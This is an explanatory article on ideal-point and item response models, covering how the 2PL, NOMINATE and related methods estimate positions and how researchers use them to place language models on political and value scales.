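# Ideal-point and item response models for placing language models on value and ideological scales

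## What it means to place a language model on a scale

Ideal-point models and item response models are statistical models that turn a set of answers into a position on a scale. Political scientists use ideal-point models to estimate where legislators stand from their recorded votes. Psychometricians use item response models to estimate ability or personality from answers to test questions. The two kinds of model are mathematically almost identical. Since about 2025, researchers have also used them to place large language models on political and value scales.

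The data form a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. An item is a question, statement, bill or court case that the researcher puts to every respondent. A respondent is whoever answers, such as a senator, a survey participant, or a language model under a stated prompt. A respondent's position, written θ, is its estimated place on the scale. In the invented matrix below, "yes" is the right-wing answer to every item, and the items run from mild to extreme.

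| | 1. Let shops open on Sundays | 2. Cut income tax slightly | 3. Cut unemployment benefit by a tenth | 4. Let private firms run most public hospitals | 5. End state pensions | Right-wing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Voter | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Model A | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| Model B | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 |

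The simplest score is the count in the last column. It gives one point each for supporting Sunday trading and ending state pensions, so the voter and Model B tie on two, although the voter's second yes was to a small tax cut and Model B's was to a proposal most conservatives would reject. Counts also depend on which items the quiz includes, so scores can change even if the respondents' views stay the same. Suppose the quiz's author replaces items 3, 4 and 5 with three proposals as mild as Sunday trading, and all four respondents agree with them. The senator and the voter now tie on five, and the two models tie on four.

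A statistical model uses the answers to estimate both the respondents' positions and the properties of the items. In the usual two-parameter model, a yes counts for more if the item separates respondents sharply, meaning that those who agree with it also tend to give right-wing answers elsewhere. An item's extremeness doesn't change the weight of a yes, but it does affect how a total is converted into a position. The same total indicates a more right-wing position on a list of extreme proposals than on a list of mild ones. Whether Model B's lone yes to ending pensions moves it far to the right therefore depends on how closely answers to that item track the other answers across many respondents, and four rows are too few to determine that.

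### Where the models come from

Political scientists have mapped legislators from their votes since the 1920s. One widely used procedure, Guttman scaling, orders legislators along a line so that, for every vote, a single point separates the Yeas from the Nays. The senator, the voter and Model A in the table fit that pattern perfectly, but Model B does not, and neither do many legislators in real voting records.

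*NOMINATE*, Poole's short history of the method of that name, describes a program he wrote in 1978 to search for the ordering of legislators with the fewest misplaced votes. His collaborator Howard Rosenthal objected that it treated all errors alike, even though a liberal such as Ted Kennedy siding with the arch-conservative Jesse Helms is much more surprising than a moderate doing so. Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, replaced the hard rule with probabilities. Legislators tend to vote for the alternative nearer to them, but chance also plays a part, and the NOMINATE program searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. They tested it on US Senate votes from 1979 to 1981 (the article was published under the same title as Poole and Rosenthal, 1985). The errors turned out to be useful, because if everyone always voted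 for the nearer alternative, the votes would reveal only the order of the cutting points and not where the alternatives lie.

The change matters most for erratic voters. A legislator who flips a coin on every vote lands at one end of the scale under the 1978 program and near the middle under NOMINATE. Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat who was strongly pro-labour and strongly against abortion, ranked third most liberal of 438 House members in the older ordering, while NOMINATE gave him −0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. Poole preferred the NOMINATE score, though he thought no placement of Kucinich was entirely satisfactory. A language model's score near the centre can likewise come from noise, or from strong answers that cancel out, as easily as from moderation.

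Psychometricians had reached much the same mathematics through their work on testing. In the early 1950s Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, proposed that the chance of a right answer depends on an underlying ability rather than on the total score. Allan Birnbaum then developed logistic versions of the theory, published in 1968 as chapters of a textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the two-parameter logistic model to that book and notes that educational testing still uses it widely. The approach appealed to testing agencies because it gives persons and items separate locations on one scale, so an agency can compare candidates who sat different versions of an exam.

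Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, brought the two lines together by pointing out, as others had noticed before them, that the spatial voting model is equivalent to the two-parameter item response model, with the ideal point in place of ability. Test makers mostly care about the items, while political scientists mostly care about the positions. With a single dimension, their version correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes in the 106th House of Representatives. That figure overstates the model's fit a little, since they dropped only the unanimous votes and lopsided ones are easy to classify. Roll-call scaling has been routine for years, and Lewis, Poole and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*, update the scores of members of Congress as new votes come in.

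### From quizzes to statistical models

Most studies instead gave language models political quizzes written for people and used the quizzes' own scoring. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen such quizzes, including Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which matches voters with parties, and the Political Compass Test. The Political Compass Test asks for agreement with 62 statements on a four-point scale and uses fixed weights to convert the answers into an economic and a social coordinate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) recovered the weights by regression and found them very unequal. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for economic items and 0.47 for social ones. Other studies simply count answers. For example, *Political Plasticity* (2026) measures economic freedom and personal freedom by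 the number of "yes" answers to ten questions each. Studies using these quizzes usually find that models trained to follow instructions come out left of centre, according to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026).

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent and tractable basis for comparing many models, and its fixed weights do make results comparable across studies. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) put politically relevant items from the World Values Survey, an academic survey, to eleven models in 30 prompt variations. The models leaned left, but the Compass exaggerated the lean for some of them.

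Wachter and colleagues object to the scoring itself, because human scales carry weights that nobody checked against language models' answers, and home-made scoring rules ignore that some items bear on the trait much more than others. An item response model estimates the weights from the responses and lets the researcher test whether an item works differently for different families of models. But the estimated weights depend on which models are in the response matrix, and a handful of very similar models provides little variation from which to estimate them.

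### What a position means for a language model

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) scaled 43 models against US legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. They use "ideology" as shorthand for the relatively stable pattern of positions a model expresses when researchers query it repeatedly on political and normative questions, without implying that the model has beliefs or inner states. Researchers can locate this pattern in the same space as the votes of human politicians. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the wider field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take the same view of personality and values in language models, and they regard it as an open question whether tests built for humans measure anything more than sophisticated statistical mimicry.

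Roll-call scaling doesn't observe beliefs either. A senator's ideal point summarises votes, and party discipline can shape a vote as much as conviction does. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it means a deviation from neutrality, and no one has a good definition of political neutrality. A position on the scale describes where a respondent stands relative to others, and the scale's zero isn't necessarily neutral.

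A language model can produce a different voting record for each prompt, because its answers depend on the role it is assigned, the wording of the question and the software settings. A senator has only one record and faces some pressure to be consistent, from party, reputation and the discomfort of self-contradiction. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to answer as a member of the House, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and they call the results role-conditioned. A statement such as "Model A stands at −0.3" is therefore incomplete without the role and the prompt. How much these matter is an empirical question. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the voter prompts, the new answers matched the originals with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). They treat this as near-invariance, but it leaves room for a fair number of changed answers.

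For the same reason, the definition of a respondent should be strict. A model given two different roles counts as two respondents, while a model that goes through the same items twice under the same prompt counts as one respondent with two runs. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), each model answers the 62 Compass items four times in each of three languages, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. The study averages the four runs into one position per model and language, and uses the spread between runs to assess how stable the placement is. Wachter and colleagues instead collected 105 responses per model to satisfy a rule of thumb that the sample should be at least five times the number of items. This gave them 630 responses to each item, all from six models in two families. The extra responses help estimate how consistently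 those six models answer, but they add no information about other models.

Even with role and prompt fixed, a model's position is specific to the set of items used to measure it. Barmettler gave language models the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, and then asked flagship models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official booklet. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with parties on the left and less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most models agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte, and the relation between a party's position and a model's agreement with it shifted in the same direction for all eight models compared. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums. Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and the change from four answer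 options to two may explain part of the drop in agreement. Still, the result counts against reading a questionnaire position as a general political disposition. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) moves further from the questionnaire format by asking models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions and comparing their votes with those of the parties.

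In all of this work, the language model is the respondent whose position the researcher wants to know. Scaling with a language model is different because the model judges the positions of other people or institutions. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 to score US senators, and *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used pairwise comparisons by three models to rank federal agencies from liberal to conservative.

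### What the model takes for granted

A position on the scale depends on the assumptions of the model that produced it, six of which matter here. The first is that the scale has a fixed zero, unit and direction, which the researcher has to set because the answers alone don't determine them. The second is that each item works the same way for every respondent, so a senator and a language model at the same position would say yes with the same probability. The third is that one number per respondent is enough to account for the systematic differences in their answers. The fourth is that the probability of a right-wing answer always rises as the position moves to the right. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) blame this assumption for estimates that put Ilhan Omar and two other left-wing members of Congress on the conservative side of the Democratic caucus. The fifth is that, among respondents at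 the same position, one answer doesn't help predict another, although Poole and Rosenthal conceded in 1983 that a run of amendments on abortion funding would probably violate this. The sixth is that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to the respondent's position and to what the answer would have been.

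## The ideal-point model and the two-parameter item response model

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives the probability p that a respondent at position θ says yes to an item:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The same model can be written in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equal a(θ − b). The log-odds are zero when θ = b, so the item location b is the position at which yes and no are equally likely. The discrimination a sets how fast the probability changes around that point. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, respondents at 0, 1 and 2 say yes 50%, 82% and 95% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 50%, 62% and 73%, so a yes is much weaker evidence of where the respondent stands.

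Political scientists can derive this curve from an assumption about how people choose between policies, which gives the parameters a and b a political meaning.

### From distances to log-odds

Suppose a legislator at θ votes on a bill. If the bill passes, policy moves to the point y, and if it fails, policy stays at the status quo n. The legislator likes a policy less the further it lies from θ. Under quadratic utility the loss grows with the square of the distance, and each option also gets a random term that covers everything else that might sway the vote:

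utility of yes = −(θ − y)² + noise

utility of no = −(θ − n)² + noise

The legislator votes yes if the first line comes out larger. Leaving the noise aside, the difference between the two lines is (θ − n)² − (θ − y)². When we expand the squares, the θ² terms cancel and leave 2(y − n)θ − (y² − n²). Since y² − n² is (y − n)(y + n), this equals

2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2)

If the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one, this expression is also the log-odds of a yes. The result is the 2PL. The item location, b = (y + n)/2, is the midpoint between the bill and the status quo, and the discrimination, a = 2(y − n), is twice the signed distance from the status quo to the bill. If the bill would move policy to the left, a is negative and the chance of a yes falls as θ rises.

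Take a bill at y = 1, a status quo at n = −0.5 and a legislator at θ = 0. The squared distances are 1 and 0.25, so the bill is worse for the legislator by 0.75. The formula gives the same difference, 2 × 1.5 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.75. Log-odds of −0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.32, so the legislator would vote for the bill about one time in three despite being nearer to the status quo.

Clinton notes in *A Brief Primer on Ideal Point Estimates* that estimators of this family differ in their assumptions about the part of utility that depends on distance and the part that is random. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, give each option an error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, because the difference between two such errors is logistic. Clinton and colleagues mainly use normal errors, which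 produce the probit model, whose curve has almost the same shape as the logistic one. With standard normal noise, the legislator's chance of voting yes would be 0.23 instead of 0.32. Most of that gap arises because standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1 for standard normal noise. Multiplying probit discriminations by roughly 1.7 makes them comparable with logistic ones from other studies.

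The votes determine a and b but not the positions of the two policies. If the noise has scale σ, then a is 2(y − n)/σ, so widening the gap between the options around the same midpoint and increasing the noise in proportion gives the same curve. A bill at 1.75 against a status quo at −1.25 with σ = 2 has a = 3 and b = 0.25, the same as the bill in the example, so the two cases can't be distinguished with any number of votes. In *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) make the general point that a study can't recover the locations of the bill and the status quo without further assumptions. A good fit doesn't show that respondents compare distances, because a test-taker who never compares two policies can produce the same curve.

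The derivation also requires two options that each have a position. A roll-call vote has these, at least in principle, in the bill and the status quo. A questionnaire statement such as "taxes on the rich are too low" has only one, and a respondent who disagrees hasn't chosen a particular alternative. A researcher can still fit the 2PL to such statements, but b is then no longer the midpoint between two options, and agreement may not rise steadily with position. Using real bills only partly solves this problem for language models. If the prompt contains only a summary of the bill, a model has to rely on its training for the status quo, and two models may in effect compare the bill with different versions of it.

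Authors write the same model in different notation. In *Text-Based Ideal Points*, Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020) use an intercept, which they call the bill's popularity, plus a slope, which they call its polarity, times the position. The intercept is called popularity because a high value means that nearly everyone votes yes whatever their ideology. Multiplying out a(θ − b) gives aθ − ab, so the polarity is a and the popularity is −ab. Clinton and colleagues subtract a term they call the difficulty, which is ab rather than b. For the bill above, the difficulty is 0.75, while the item location b is 0.25. When a is close to zero, dividing by it to get b can produce a very large number, which only means that the item has no useful location.

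### How W-NOMINATE differs

W-NOMINATE, a later version of Poole and Rosenthal's program, keeps the two options and the logistic noise but changes the utility function. As Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011) explain in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, the utility of an option at distance d from the legislator is

β e^(−w²d²/2)

which traces a bell curve, hence the name Gaussian utility. The weight w controls how wide the bell is, and β how much distance matters relative to noise. The program starts from w = 0.5 and β = 15. Since utility never falls below zero or rises above β, the log-odds of a vote can't exceed β however the options lie.

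The Gaussian utility curve has almost the same shape as the quadratic one near the respondent's own position, but the two differ in the tails. Quadratic utility falls faster and faster with distance, so a legislator far from both options is almost certain to choose the nearer one. Gaussian utility flattens out, so the same legislator is nearly indifferent between them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighters and has to choose between 1,000 and 998 of them. She hardly cares under Gaussian utility, whereas under quadratic utility the difference between 1,000 and 998 matters more to her than the difference between 60 and 58.

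The table gives the probability of a yes vote on the same bill, with the bill at 1 and the status quo at −0.5, using Gaussian utility and W-NOMINATE's starting values.

| Position | Quadratic utility | Gaussian utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| −2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| −5 | below 0.000001 | 0.26 |
| −8 | below 0.000001 | 0.50 |

W-NOMINATE keeps all positions between −1 and +1, or inside a circle of radius one when there are two dimensions, so the last three positions fall outside its range and only illustrate the shape of the function. Respondents with extreme answers can cluster at this boundary, whereas the 2PL has no boundary.

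Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a quadratic or Gaussian curve fits better. The quadratic curve is the first term of a series expansion of the Gaussian one, so they multiplied the remaining terms by a number between 0 and 1, which they estimated from the votes. For almost the whole history of the US Congress, the estimate was close to 1, meaning the curve was nearly Gaussian. However, the choice of curve had relatively little effect on the legislators' positions. When Clinton and colleagues scaled the 106th House both ways, the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996. Part of the remaining difference arose because W-NOMINATE by default drops votes with a losing side below 2.5% and legislators with fewer than 20 votes. This left it with 871 roll calls, compared with 1,073 for the Bayesian model. The extra lopsided votes helped the Bayesian model distinguish among the most liberal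 Democrats.

The two methods agreed for a chamber with 440 members and a single strong dimension, but they may not agree for a few dozen language models. The tails matter when a model is far to one side of every item.

### Scoring one respondent by hand

Suppose the item parameters are already known, as they would be for an established test. Three items all have a = 1.5, with locations −1, 0 and 1, and a respondent answers yes, yes, no. The probability of these answers at position θ is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃), which is 0.09 at θ = −1, 0.33 at 0, 0.39 at 1 and 0.17 at 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the position where this probability is highest, which is between 0 and 1.

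That probability peaks where the slope of its logarithm is zero. For the 2PL, this slope is the sum over items of a(x − p), where x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Since a is the same for all three items here, the slope is zero where the expected number of yeses equals the actual number, which is two. At θ = 0 the three probabilities are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, which add up to 1.5. At θ = 0.62 they are 0.92, 0.72 and 0.36, which add up to 2, so the respondent's position is about 0.62.

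How precise that estimate is depends on how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak. Statisticians call this curvature the information, and for the 2PL it is the sum over items of

a²p(1 − p)

At 0.62 the three items contribute 0.17, 0.46 and 0.52, for a total of 1.14. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information, here 0.94. A rough 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5, which covers most places a respondent could plausibly be. (The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so with three items even that interval is only a guide.)

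Because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, an item is most informative about respondents close to its location. The item at −1 contributes little here because this respondent was almost certain to say yes to it. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it provides at its own location. An item with a = 1.5 can contribute at most 0.56, so it would take about 20 such items, all located at the respondent's position, to bring the standard error down to 0.3.

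Two similar-looking questionnaires can thus measure precisely at different points on a trait. In *Human- vs. AI-generated tests*, Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues (2025) compared a validated questionnaire on bodily awareness with two versions written by ChatGPT. The wording was superficially similar, but the items differed in how their information was spread along the trait. The earlier quiz of mild proposals, on which the senator and the voter tied, provides little information about anyone on the right.

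The standard error also differs from the spread between repeated runs. If a language model's settings make it give the same three answers every time, its estimate will be 0.62 on every run, but the standard error will still be 0.94 because three answers are compatible with a wide range of positions.

### Why the pattern of answers drops out

The log-likelihood of a set of answers under the 2PL is the sum over items of xa(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b))). Summed over items, the first term equals θ times the sum of ax, minus the sum of abx. The sum of abx doesn't contain θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. The logarithmic term doesn't contain the answers. If the item parameters are known, the answers therefore affect the estimate of θ only through S, the sum of the discriminations of the items answered yes. S is called a sufficient statistic for θ.

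In the example, any two yeses give S = 3, so a respondent who says no to the mildest item and yes to the other two is also placed at 0.62. The standard error is again 0.94, because the information depends on the position and the items, not on the answers. But at every position, this pattern is e³, or about 20, times less probable than yes, yes, no. That factor is evidence about whether the model fits the respondent, and the 2PL does not use it when assigning the position.

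The voter and Model B each gave two right-wing answers in the earlier quiz, so they share a position unless the tax and pension items differ in discrimination. Such a difference can matter a lot. If the discrimination of the item at location 1 falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the pattern yes, yes, no still has S = 3 but now gives θ = 1.21, because a no to such a weak item barely lowers the estimate. The pattern yes, no, yes has S = 2 and gives θ = −0.17. A position alone doesn't show which answers produced it, so a study should also report how probable each respondent's pattern was.

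Maximum likelihood also gives no finite estimate for respondents who answer every item the same way. If a respondent answers yes to all three items, the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases. A common remedy is to treat positions as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and to choose the θ that maximizes the likelihood multiplied by that distribution's density. The estimate for three yeses is then 1.05. This method also moves the other estimates towards 0, and the shift is large with so few items. For example, the estimate for yes, yes, no falls from 0.62 to 0.34.

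### Answers on more than two levels

Many questionnaires offer ordered answers, such as strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. Reducing these to yes or no would discard how strongly the respondent agreed or disagreed. The graded response model and the generalized partial credit model avoid this by applying the 2PL several times within each item. Both give the item one discrimination a and one fewer threshold than it has options, but they differ in what each threshold separates.

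In the graded response model, a threshold separates all the options above it from all those below:

log-odds of option k or higher = a(θ − bₖ)

The probability of one particular option is then the chance of reaching it minus the chance of reaching the next one up. In the generalized partial credit model, a threshold separates two neighbouring options:

log-odds of option k rather than option k − 1 = a(θ − bₖ)

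Both models reduce to the 2PL when an item has two options, but with more options the same parameter values mean different things in each model. The probabilities below are for a respondent at 0.62 and an item with a = 1.5 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Generalized partial credit | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

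Only the partial credit model keeps the weighted sum. If the options are numbered 0 to 3 and each answer is multiplied by its item's discrimination, the total again contains all the information the model uses to estimate θ. So a researcher who scores answers 0 to 3 and adds them with weights has implicitly adopted that model. The graded response model has no such sum, and the effect of moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" on the estimate of θ depends on where the thresholds lie.

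A four-option item also provides more information than a yes/no item, but less than three separate yes/no items. Under the graded response model, the item in the table provides information of 0.67 at θ = 0.62. A yes/no item at the best of the three thresholds would provide 0.52, and three yes/no items, one at each threshold, would provide 1.14 in total.

Each additional response option adds a threshold to estimate for every item. For their 18 items with seven options each, Angelelli and colleagues made each threshold the sum of a location for the item and a shift common to all items. This requires estimating 24 numbers instead of 108, but it assumes that the options are spaced identically on every item. The older partial credit model instead reduces the number of parameters by giving all items the same discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) rejected it because of that restriction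 in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*.

Choi and colleagues applied the graded response model to language models that grade texts or images. In their set-up, θ is the quality of the text or image, and reworded versions of the grading prompt serve as the items. Some models use only part of the answer scale. If a model never gives a 1 or a 2 out of 5, the data can determine only two of the four thresholds. Choi and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't compare thresholds and discriminations across such models, and compared the estimates of θ instead. Opinion studies have the same problem when no language model in the sample chooses "strongly agree" on an item.

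### When the items are unknown too

Studies of language models rarely have item parameters in advance, so they must estimate positions and item parameters from the same response matrix. Estimating either would be easy if the other were known. A logistic regression of an item's answers on known positions would give that item's parameters, and respondents could be scored as above using known item parameters.

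Poole and colleagues describe how W-NOMINATE estimates the bills while holding the legislators fixed, then the legislators while holding the bills fixed, then β and the weights, and repeats the cycle until each set of estimates correlates at 0.99 or better with the previous one. The weak point of this approach is the number of unknowns. The 105th Senate had 100 members and 534 votes that weren't unanimous, so a one-dimensional model has 100 positions and 1,068 item parameters to estimate. Each additional senator adds one unknown and each additional vote adds two, but the usual theory of maximum likelihood assumes that the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow. Clinton and colleagues point out that the usual standard errors are invalid for this reason. Poole and Rosenthal computed theirs as if the bill parameters were known, and acknowledged that this wasn't strictly valid. The 0.94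 in the example also assumes known item parameters, and would be too small if they were estimated. Later versions of W-NOMINATE offer a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new votes from the fitted model, re-estimates all the parameters and measures how much the positions move.

Marginal likelihood, the standard approach in testing, leaves only the item parameters to estimate. It treats the positions as draws from a distribution, usually the standard normal, and averages each respondent's likelihood over all possible positions. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the item parameters and alternates between two steps. The first step calculates how probable each position is for each respondent. For example, suppose the only possible positions are −1, 0 and 1, with prior weights proportional to the normal curve. The respondent who answered yes, yes, no then has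 probabilities 0.08, 0.54 and 0.38. The second step refits every item by logistic regression, counting this respondent as 0.08 of a person at −1, 0.54 at 0 and 0.38 at 1. The algorithm repeats both steps until the item parameters barely change, and then scores the respondents.

Roll-call analysis is mainly concerned with legislators' positions, so Seo and colleagues reverse the method. They treat each position as a fixed unknown and average over the bill parameters, which they assume to be normally distributed. These averages have no exact formula, so they rewrite the logistic curve as a mixture of bell-shaped curves, which makes each step of an approximate EM algorithm manageable. On congressional votes, their standard errors closely matched those from the parametric bootstrap and took far less computing time.

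Bayesian sampling puts probability distributions on both positions and item parameters. Clinton and colleagues give the positions a standard normal distribution and the item parameters a much wider normal distribution with variance 25. Their sampler then repeats three steps. First, it draws a value for the difference in utility between yes and no for every vote, positive if the legislator voted yes and negative otherwise. It then draws new item parameters from a regression of these values on the current positions, and finally new positions from a regression on the current item parameters. After many rounds, the draws follow the joint distribution of all the unknowns, given the votes. For one-dimensional models, they usually ran between 50,000 and 500,000 rounds and kept only every hundredth or thousandth. Half a million rounds for the 106th Senate took just over three hours on a desktop computer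 of the time.

The draws can be used to answer questions that a list of estimates and standard errors can't. For example, one can find the median senator by ranking the senators in every draw and counting how often each comes out in the middle. Susan Collins did so in 98% of draws. No senator ranked 33rd from the left, the position whose vote decides whether a liberal president's veto stands, in more than 12% of draws, even though the location of whoever holds that rank was quite certain. The same counting would show how secure a ranking of language models is. A table of point estimates can place one model tenth and another eleventh even when their order is reversed in almost half the draws.

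When data are scarce, the estimates depend partly on the assumed distributions. Choi and colleagues report marginal reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty, and treat values above 0.7 as acceptable. For the three-item test with a standard normal distribution of positions, marginal reliability is only about 0.5.

### Principal components analysis

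Principal components analysis is older and simpler than any of these methods. It gives each respondent a score and each item a weight, chosen so that the item's average plus weight times score predicts the recorded answers with the least squared error. The 2PL also adds an intercept to a slope times a position, but it passes the result through the logistic curve to get a probability. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes models built on such products as an extension of principal components to binary data.

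Clinton and colleagues describe a fast way to estimate legislators' positions from roll-call votes. They subtract row and column averages from the vote matrix, compute the correlation between every pair of legislators, and use the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix as the positions. This eigenvector is the single set of scores that best reproduces the correlations. Both NOMINATE and their own sampler use these estimates as starting values.

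In the 2PL, the logistic curve makes an additional yes move the estimated position further near the ends of the scale than near the middle. On 20 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0, going from 10 yeses to 11 moves the estimate by 0.13, while going from 18 to 19 moves it by 0.50. Without the curve, every additional yes to equally weighted items moves the score by the same amount. As a result, in the 106th House, the Bayesian model and W-NOMINATE spread out extreme legislators whom principal components bunched together. Principal components also treats a no as the number 0 and a yes as 1, so its fitted values can fall below 0 or above 1 and can't serve as probabilities. The version Clinton and colleagues compared also provides no standard errors.

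The two methods will usually rank respondents who score near the middle of a long questionnaire in much the same order. They are most likely to disagree about a language model that gives the left-wing answer to nearly everything, because its position depends on how the method treats the last few items.

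## Setting the zero, the unit and the direction of the scale

The respondent who answered yes, yes, no came out at 0.62 because the three items had locations −1, 0 and 1. If the locations had been 99, 100 and 101, the estimate would have been 100.62, and every answer would have had the same probability as before. When a study estimates items and respondents together, both sets of numbers fit the answers equally well, so the researcher has to choose one.

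### Changes that leave the likelihood the same

The predictions of the 2PL depend on the parameters only through a(θ − b). Take any number m and any positive number s, and replace the parameters of every respondent and item with

θ* = (θ − m)/s

b* = (b − m)/s

a* = sa

The new log-odds are sa × (θ − b)/s = a(θ − b), so the predicted probabilities and the likelihood don't change. The number m shifts the zero, and s stretches or shrinks the unit.

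Reversing the sign of every θ, b and a reflects the scale, again without changing the likelihood. Suppose a respondent at θ = 1.5 answers an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The log-odds of a yes are 1.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.5. After the reversal they are −1.5 × (−1.5 + 0.5), which is also 1.5.

Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, call these problems additive aliasing, multiplicative aliasing and reflection invariance. They point out that respondents and items have to shift by the same amount, because subtracting the respondents' average from the positions and the items' average from the locations would change the predictions. The unit is arbitrary only because the model estimates the discriminations. The Rasch model, a simpler relative of the 2PL, fixes every discrimination at 1, so moving one unit always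 changes the log-odds by one and only the zero remains to be set.

Clinton and colleagues compare the scale to temperature, where the zero and the size of a degree are both conventions. Comparisons of distances hold under any choice of zero and unit, but ratios of positions don't. Suppose a study puts Model A at −0.4, a voter at 0.1 and a senator at 1.1. The senator is twice as far from the voter as Model A is, wherever the zero is set and whatever the unit. The senator's position is also eleven times the voter's, but that ratio changes if the zero moves.

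### How many constraints the scale needs

In one dimension, the researcher needs two numerical constraints to set the zero and the unit, plus a choice of direction. Fixing the positions of two respondents, such as Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1, sets all three. Requiring the positions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 sets only the zero and the unit, so the scale can still run in either direction.

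A second dimension raises the number of constraints needed from two to six. Each respondent now has two coordinates, and each item has a separate discrimination for each coordinate. The zero can shift along both axes, which accounts for two of the six constraints. The other four correspond to the entries of a two-by-two matrix that can stretch, shear or rotate the space while the items' discriminations adjust to compensate. In general, d dimensions need d(d + 1) constraints, so a researcher with two dimensions has to fix the positions of three respondents. Setting both means to 0, both standard deviations to 1 and the correlation between the axes to 0 supplies only five constraints. The space can still rotate, and *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) shows that rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged. A 45-degree turn can therefore replace an economic axis and a social axis with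 two mixtures of them that fit the votes equally well. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) describes the common remedy of letting one chosen item depend only on the first dimension. The choice of that item then partly determines what the first axis means.

Leaving the direction of the scale open can ruin the estimates. Bafumi and colleagues warn that if a Bayesian sampler visits both mirror images of the scale, every respondent's average position is zero, which could be misread as everyone being a centrist. Researchers usually set the direction using outside knowledge about someone at one end of the scale. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025), for example, suggests requiring the most extreme conservative legislators to have positive positions. For the US Supreme Court, Bafumi and colleagues could have required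 Antonin Scalia to be positive or William Douglas to be negative. A centrist such as Sandra Day O'Connor would be a poor choice because her position is close to zero, so the votes fit about equally well with her on either side. Bafumi and colleagues recommend plotting the sampled values of the constrained parameter. If the values pile up against zero, the constraint has cut the distribution at an arbitrary point.

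A set of language models that all give similar answers may contain none that is clearly on the right, as Scalia was on the Supreme Court. The researcher can then set the direction with an item for which "yes" is clearly the right-wing answer, by requiring its discrimination to be positive. Constraining every item in this way is riskier. Bafumi and colleagues did not do so because the advance coding of Supreme Court votes as liberal or conservative contained mistakes, and they wanted to be able to find them with the model.

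### What zero and one unit mean

The four usual ways of fixing the scale give its numbers different meanings.

| How the researcher fixes the scale | Zero | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the positions, or give them a standard normal prior | The average respondent in the sample | One standard deviation of the sample |
| Pin two respondents at −1 and +1 | The midpoint between the two | Half the distance between them |
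| Reuse item parameters from an earlier study | The zero of that study | The unit of that study |
| Pin two artificial extremes at −1 and +1 | The midpoint between two invented respondents | Half the distance between them |

The standard normal prior is the most common choice. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) uses it because most of the literature does, and notes that it helps with only some of the identification problems. The prior keeps the average close to zero without fixing it there. Bafumi and colleagues prefer to let the parameters vary freely during estimation, then subtract the respondents' mean and divide by their standard deviation, adjusting the item parameters to match.

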